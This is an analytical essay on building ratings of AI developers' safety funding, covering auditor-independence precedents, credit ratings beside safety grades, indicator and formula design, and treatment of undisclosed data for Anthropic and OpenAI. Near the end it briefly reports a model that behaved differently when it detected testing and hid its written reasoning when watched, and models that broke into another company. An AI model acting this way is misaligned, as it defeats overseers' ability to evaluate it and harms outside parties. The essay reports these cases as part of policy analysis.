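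The United States already funds its supervision of auditors with a levy on listed companies and brokers. The levy pays for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditing firms. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. A body that supervised AI raters could face similar attacks, especially if its findings embarrassed powerful companies.

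Philanthropic funding can involve less obvious conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large fundraising round in 2021, and the institute's index ranks Anthropic first. Outside reviewers gave the grades, and other ratings also put Anthropic near the top, so the ranking isn't evidence of bias. But a credit agency would have to manage a tie like that formally, and a safety rater should at least disclose it beside the grade.

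In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured products, so that issuers couldn't choose their own. The final Dodd-Frank Act only required a study of the idea, and regulators never adopted it.

A field experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study of 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.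 The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested these changes together, so random assignment alone might achieve less. It also relied on pollution readings that a second technician could check, whereas two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a project is safety work. There may also be too few qualified raters of AI developers for random assignment to help. If only three groups could do the work and all of them had contracts with the largest developers, choosing among them at random wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

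## How could a rating of safety funding be built?

No one publishes a rating of safety funding. Combining a company's credit rating, as a measure of its capacity to fund safety work, with its safety grade, as a measure of its commitment, would be the easiest way to make one but would work badly, as the ratings of four companies show.

### Credit ratings beside safety grades

The credit ratings in the table are the latest reported by early December 2026. The safety grades come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

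| Company | AI developer | Credit rating | Safety grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | AA+ from S&P, Aa2 from Moody's | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Meta | AA- from S&P, negative outlook | D+ (1.32) |
| SpaceX | xAI | BBB from S&P, Baa1 from Moody's, BBB+ from Fitch | F (0.65) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | BB+ from KBRA only | C+ (2.66) |

The table lists the companies from best credit rating to worst. Ranking them by safety grade instead moves Anthropic from last to first and leaves the other three in the same order, so the two rankings disagree only about Anthropic. Its only credit rating comes from a smaller agency that had limited data. But a more generous agency wouldn't remove the disagreement, because Anthropic would need AAA, ten notches higher, to lead both lists.

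Four companies are too few to measure how closely the two kinds of rating are related. Even if the ratings were unrelated, the two orderings would be identical one time in 24. The table does show that a developer can rank first on one list and last on the other.

Credit and safety ratings can also move in opposite directions. Meta's safety grade rose from D to D+ in July, but in October S&P lowered its outlook on the company to negative, which means a downgrade is more likely. S&P did so because it expected Meta's AI spending to leave cash deficits of $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending*. *Alphabet Anleihe* (2026) also reports that when Alphabet and Meta both sold bonds in euros in early November, Meta had to offer bond buyers a premium about 1.4 times as large as Alphabet's.

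SpaceX's rating is the least useful of the four for judging an AI developer. Cloonan reports in *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say* that S&P weighed strong rocket and satellite businesses against an AI business with an "unclear monetization path". Moody's mentioned regulatory risks from AI, but tied them to data centres and their on-site power plants, not to anything xAI's models might do. Combining the two existing ratings would therefore give xAI credit for its owner's rocket and satellite businesses.

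### Two grades, eight indicators

The scheme below, invented for illustration, gives each developer two grades from 0 to 100, one for capacity and one for commitment. Each grade is the unweighted average of its indicator scores, and each indicator is scored linearly between the two ends of its scale.

| Indicator | Scores 0 | Scores 100 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity** | | | |
| Liquidity | No cash | Cash for three years of contracted payments | Audited accounts |
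| Coverage | Safety coverage ratio of 0 or less | Ratio of 2 or more | Accounts and a planned safety budget |
| Flexibility | No future payments can be avoided | All of them can | Notes on contracts in company filings |
| **Commitment** | | | |
| Safety share | No research compute goes to safety | One third does | The developer's own report |
| Trend | Safety compute halved in a year | It doubled | Two reports using one definition |
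| Binding rules | None | Money in a trust the developer can't take back | Charters, contracts and laws |
| Pledges | The developer broke every pledge that came due | It kept them all | A dated list of public promises |
| Outside verification | No outsider can check the safety share | Outsiders audit it regularly | The auditor's published report |

The liquidity measure uses average payments over the next several years, because past spending makes a fast-growing developer look much financially safer than it is. The coverage ratio compares free cash before safety spending with planned safety spending. Flexibility matters because a developer that can't avoid most of its payments will have to cut elsewhere, and safety work is easy to cut.

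The scheme measures both the share of a developer's spending that goes to safety and the trend in the amount spent on it, because one can rise while the other falls. The trend should come from yearly totals, since a single week may not be typical.

The scale for binding rules has three intermediate scores. A developer gets 25 if its charter or governance protects safety without naming an amount, 50 if it has published a minimum amount, and 75 if an independent body must approve any cut below that minimum. A rule that lapses when competitors misbehave deserves little credit. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's promises are also conditional. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that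 the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

A kept pledge scores 1, a broken or withdrawn pledge scores 0, and a pledge that the developer openly postponed or only partly kept scores 0.5. The rater has to list the pledges before checking whether they were kept. Otherwise the list will contain the pledges that made the news, and broken pledges get more coverage than kept ones.

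### Why the formula matters

Suppose a developer scores 80 for capacity and 30 for commitment. The average of the two scores is 55, the geometric mean (the square root of 80 × 30) is about 49, and the minimum is 30. The table compares this developer with two others.

| Developer | Capacity | Commitment | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich but reluctant | 80 | 30 | 55 | 49 | 30 |
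| Middling | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Willing but poor | 30 | 80 | 55 | 49 | 30 |

The average ranks the middling developer last, while the other two formulas rank it first. All three give the rich developer and the poor one the same score, although those developers need opposite remedies.

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* in 2008, and much of its advice on formulas concerns whether a high score in one area should make up for a low score in another. With an average, a point gained in one area always offsets a point lost in another. With a geometric mean, the trade-off depends on the scores. For the rich but reluctant developer, which scores 80 for capacity and 30 for commitment, one more point of commitment raises the result as much as about 2.7 more points of capacity (80 divided by 30). With a minimum,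 capacity can't make up for missing commitment at all.

The United Nations faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it switched from a simple average to a geometric mean, partly so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health. The economist Martin Ravallion then pointed out that the new formula placed a far lower value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones, which few people would defend if it were stated openly. Any formula for combining scores sets trade-offs like this, and a rater should publish them.

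For safety funding, the strongest case is for using the minimum of a developer's capacity and willingness scores. A developer that could afford $3 billion of safety work but is willing to pay for only $1 billion will fund $1 billion, as will one that wants to spend $3 billion but has only $1 billion. A government that wants a floor for its suppliers should therefore use the minimum. It tracks progress poorly, though, because a developer whose willingness score is lower could raise its capacity from 80 to 100 without changing its rating. The geometric mean would reflect that improvement and still penalise imbalance, so it suits a yearly ranking. The average suits only readers who believe that money can substitute for willingness, or the reverse.

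The best default is to print the two grades side by side and let readers combine them if they want to.

Within each grade, an arithmetic mean works better than a geometric mean. The five commitment indicators are all imperfect evidence of the same thing, so averaging them tends to dilute an error in any one. A geometric mean would fall to zero if a single indicator did, and several will often be zero or unknown.

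### What to do about silence

Suppose a developer has known scores of 60, 70 and 50 on three of the five commitment indicators, and hasn't disclosed the other two. The known scores add up to 180. If both missing scores were 0, the grade would be 180 ÷ 5, or 36, and if both were 100, it would be 380 ÷ 5, or 76. Without further assumptions, a rater can say only that the grade lies between 36 and 76.

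Averaging only the three known scores gives a grade of 60, but this method rewards secrecy. If the two missing scores are both 20, full disclosure would lower the grade to 44.

Scoring silence as zero reverses the incentive. The silent developer gets 36, and would get 44 by disclosing its two scores of 20. Economic theory gives this rule some support. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, and buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, then every seller except the worst gains by disclosing. But people don't reliably assume the worst. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), players tended to withhold bad numbers, and the other players overestimated the numbers withheld. Some readers shown a range of 36 to 76 would probably settle on the middle, 56, which is again higher than the 44 the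 developer would get by disclosing.

But a rater that scores missing information as zero is claiming something it doesn't know. xAI, for example, may have a safety team that it never described. Some gaps also aren't the developer's fault. A developer that publishes its safety share for the first time can't show a trend, and scoring the trend as zero would give it the same score as a developer that had halved its safety work.

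The better rule is to publish the whole range and use its lower end when a ranking or pass mark needs a single number. Developers then still have an incentive to disclose, but an unknown budget isn't treated as zero. The rater should also give the reason for each gap, because refusing to answer is worse than never having been asked. It should withhold a grade when the range is too wide to be useful. The worked example sets that limit at 25 points, which allows one missing indicator out of five but not one out of three.

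### Applying the scheme to Anthropic and OpenAI

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 77 | Unknown |
| Coverage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flexibility | 21 | Unknown |
| **Capacity** | **33 to 66 (grade withheld)** | **0 to 100 (grade withheld)** |
| Safety share | 18 | Unknown |
| Trend | Unknown | Unknown |
| Binding rules | 25 | 25 |
| Pledges | 50 | 17 to 50 |
| Outside verification | 25 | 0 |
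| **Commitment** | **24 to 44** | **8 to 55 (grade withheld)** |

**Anthropic's capacity.** Anthropic's cash at the end of September and the proceeds of its listing come to roughly $245 billion before fees. Its contracts require an average of about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the cash covers 2.3 years out of three, which gives a liquidity score of 77. This leaves out the $15 billion credit line and an option, reported by The Business Times, to borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Counting the notes would raise the score to about 100, but the three lenders are also suppliers and could be short of money in the same slump.

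About $186 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments (21%) depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. This share probably overstates Anthropic's flexibility, because the company may not control all of the conditions.

Anthropic's coverage score has to stay blank because the company hasn't published a planned safety budget and the score depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 after paying for safety, so its ratio for that period was probably above 1 whatever the safety work cost. In the 12 months after September, its contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion, but at the third-quarter rate it would bring in only $67.2 billion. Without growth, the ratio would therefore be below zero even before counting wages.

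**Anthropic's commitment.** Anthropic scores 18 for safety share because it reported using 6% of its research compute for safety in one week in July, against a target of one third. A 2024 paper in *Science* proposed that target for whole research budgets, so applying it to compute is a judgement. With a target of 20%, the score would be 30. Anthropic has published only one figure, so it has no trend yet. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its status as a public benefit corporation earn it only 25 for binding rules, because neither guarantees an amount of safety funding.

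The score for pledges rests on three promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control (0). It promised in September to admit outside evaluators and did so within about a month (1). In May, according to its public log of changes to its safety goals, it moved the first deadline for its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September (½). It said that another of its safety goals needed the resources more. The third promise gets half a point because the date slipped but the resources stayed in safety work.

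Anthropic has said that the evaluators will monitor measurements such as its split of compute. It scores 25 for outside verification until one of them reports on that split. METR's November study shows the uses and limits of outside access. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with researchers, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The study did not cover safety spending. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also accepted that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

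Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) adds nothing to this score because it is a self-assessment. The company assesses itself against five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and its own Trust provides closing comments. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and raters should apply the same standard.

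No one outside OpenAI can rate its capacity without its cooperation. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in August. Since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, it was probably spending more than it earned. It could do that for years if it had $200 billion in the bank, but not if it had $10 billion, and it hasn't published its cash balance.

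OpenAI's commitment is slightly easier to judge. OpenAI gets 25 for binding rules because a charity controls it and a safety committee oversees its work, though again no amount is guaranteed. Its monitoring costs can't serve as a safety share because outsiders don't know the total. OpenAI weakened its promise to pause (0) and admitted outside evaluators on narrower terms than Anthropic did (½). Its third pledge, the compute it promised for superalignment in 2023, could count as anything from 0 to 1 because outsiders can't check it. OpenAI gets 0 for outside verification because none of its evaluators will check whether it keeps its commitments.

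Only one of the four grades has a range narrow enough to publish, and even that one depends heavily on the rater's judgment. If a second rater gave Anthropic 25 more points for binding rules, pledges and outside verification, its commitment score would be 39 to 59 instead of 24 to 44. Missing data and the rater's discretion contribute about equally to the uncertainty. OpenAI's range contains all of Anthropic's, so the scheme can't show which company is more committed. Half a page of figures from OpenAI (its cash, its contracted payments, and its safety compute for the past two years) would narrow its ranges more than any improvement in the method.

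### Spending is not safety

A developer could score 100 on both grades and still release a dangerous model, because some of the safety work it pays for may fail. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index doubt two of the main lines of research, studying how models work inside and reading the reasoning they write down, because "detection is not prevention". If they are right, a developer could double its spending on both and reduce the risk very little. A developer that spent less but had a better idea would be safer and get a lower grade.

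A measure of spending would include the cost of OpenAI's pause in training its Astra model, but not the results of the tests on the model. According to Rodriguez, Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

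The usual reply is that spending still shows priorities. Wheatley reports that Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing its split of compute, which shows where a developer is focusing and how that changes. A developer can state its priorities without giving anything up, but compute used for a safety experiment can't also train the next product. That is a sacrifice for Anthropic, which told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

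This reply works only when the developer had a real choice. OpenAI built its monitoring system after its own models had broken into another company, when it would have been hard to do nothing, so the amount it spent may reflect its fear of lawsuits more than its priorities. High spending can also be a sign of danger, because a developer whose model is good at hacking needs more monitoring than one with a harmless model.

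Comparing spending levels at two developers reveals little about which cares more about safety, but changes in one developer's spending reveal more, particularly in a bad year. If a developer cut its research compute by 30% and its safety compute by 10%, it would be protecting safety over something it could have sold. If it instead cut safety compute by 60%, that would be stronger evidence of its priorities than any statement of values. The trend indicator would distinguish these cases, but it needs two years of figures, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published.
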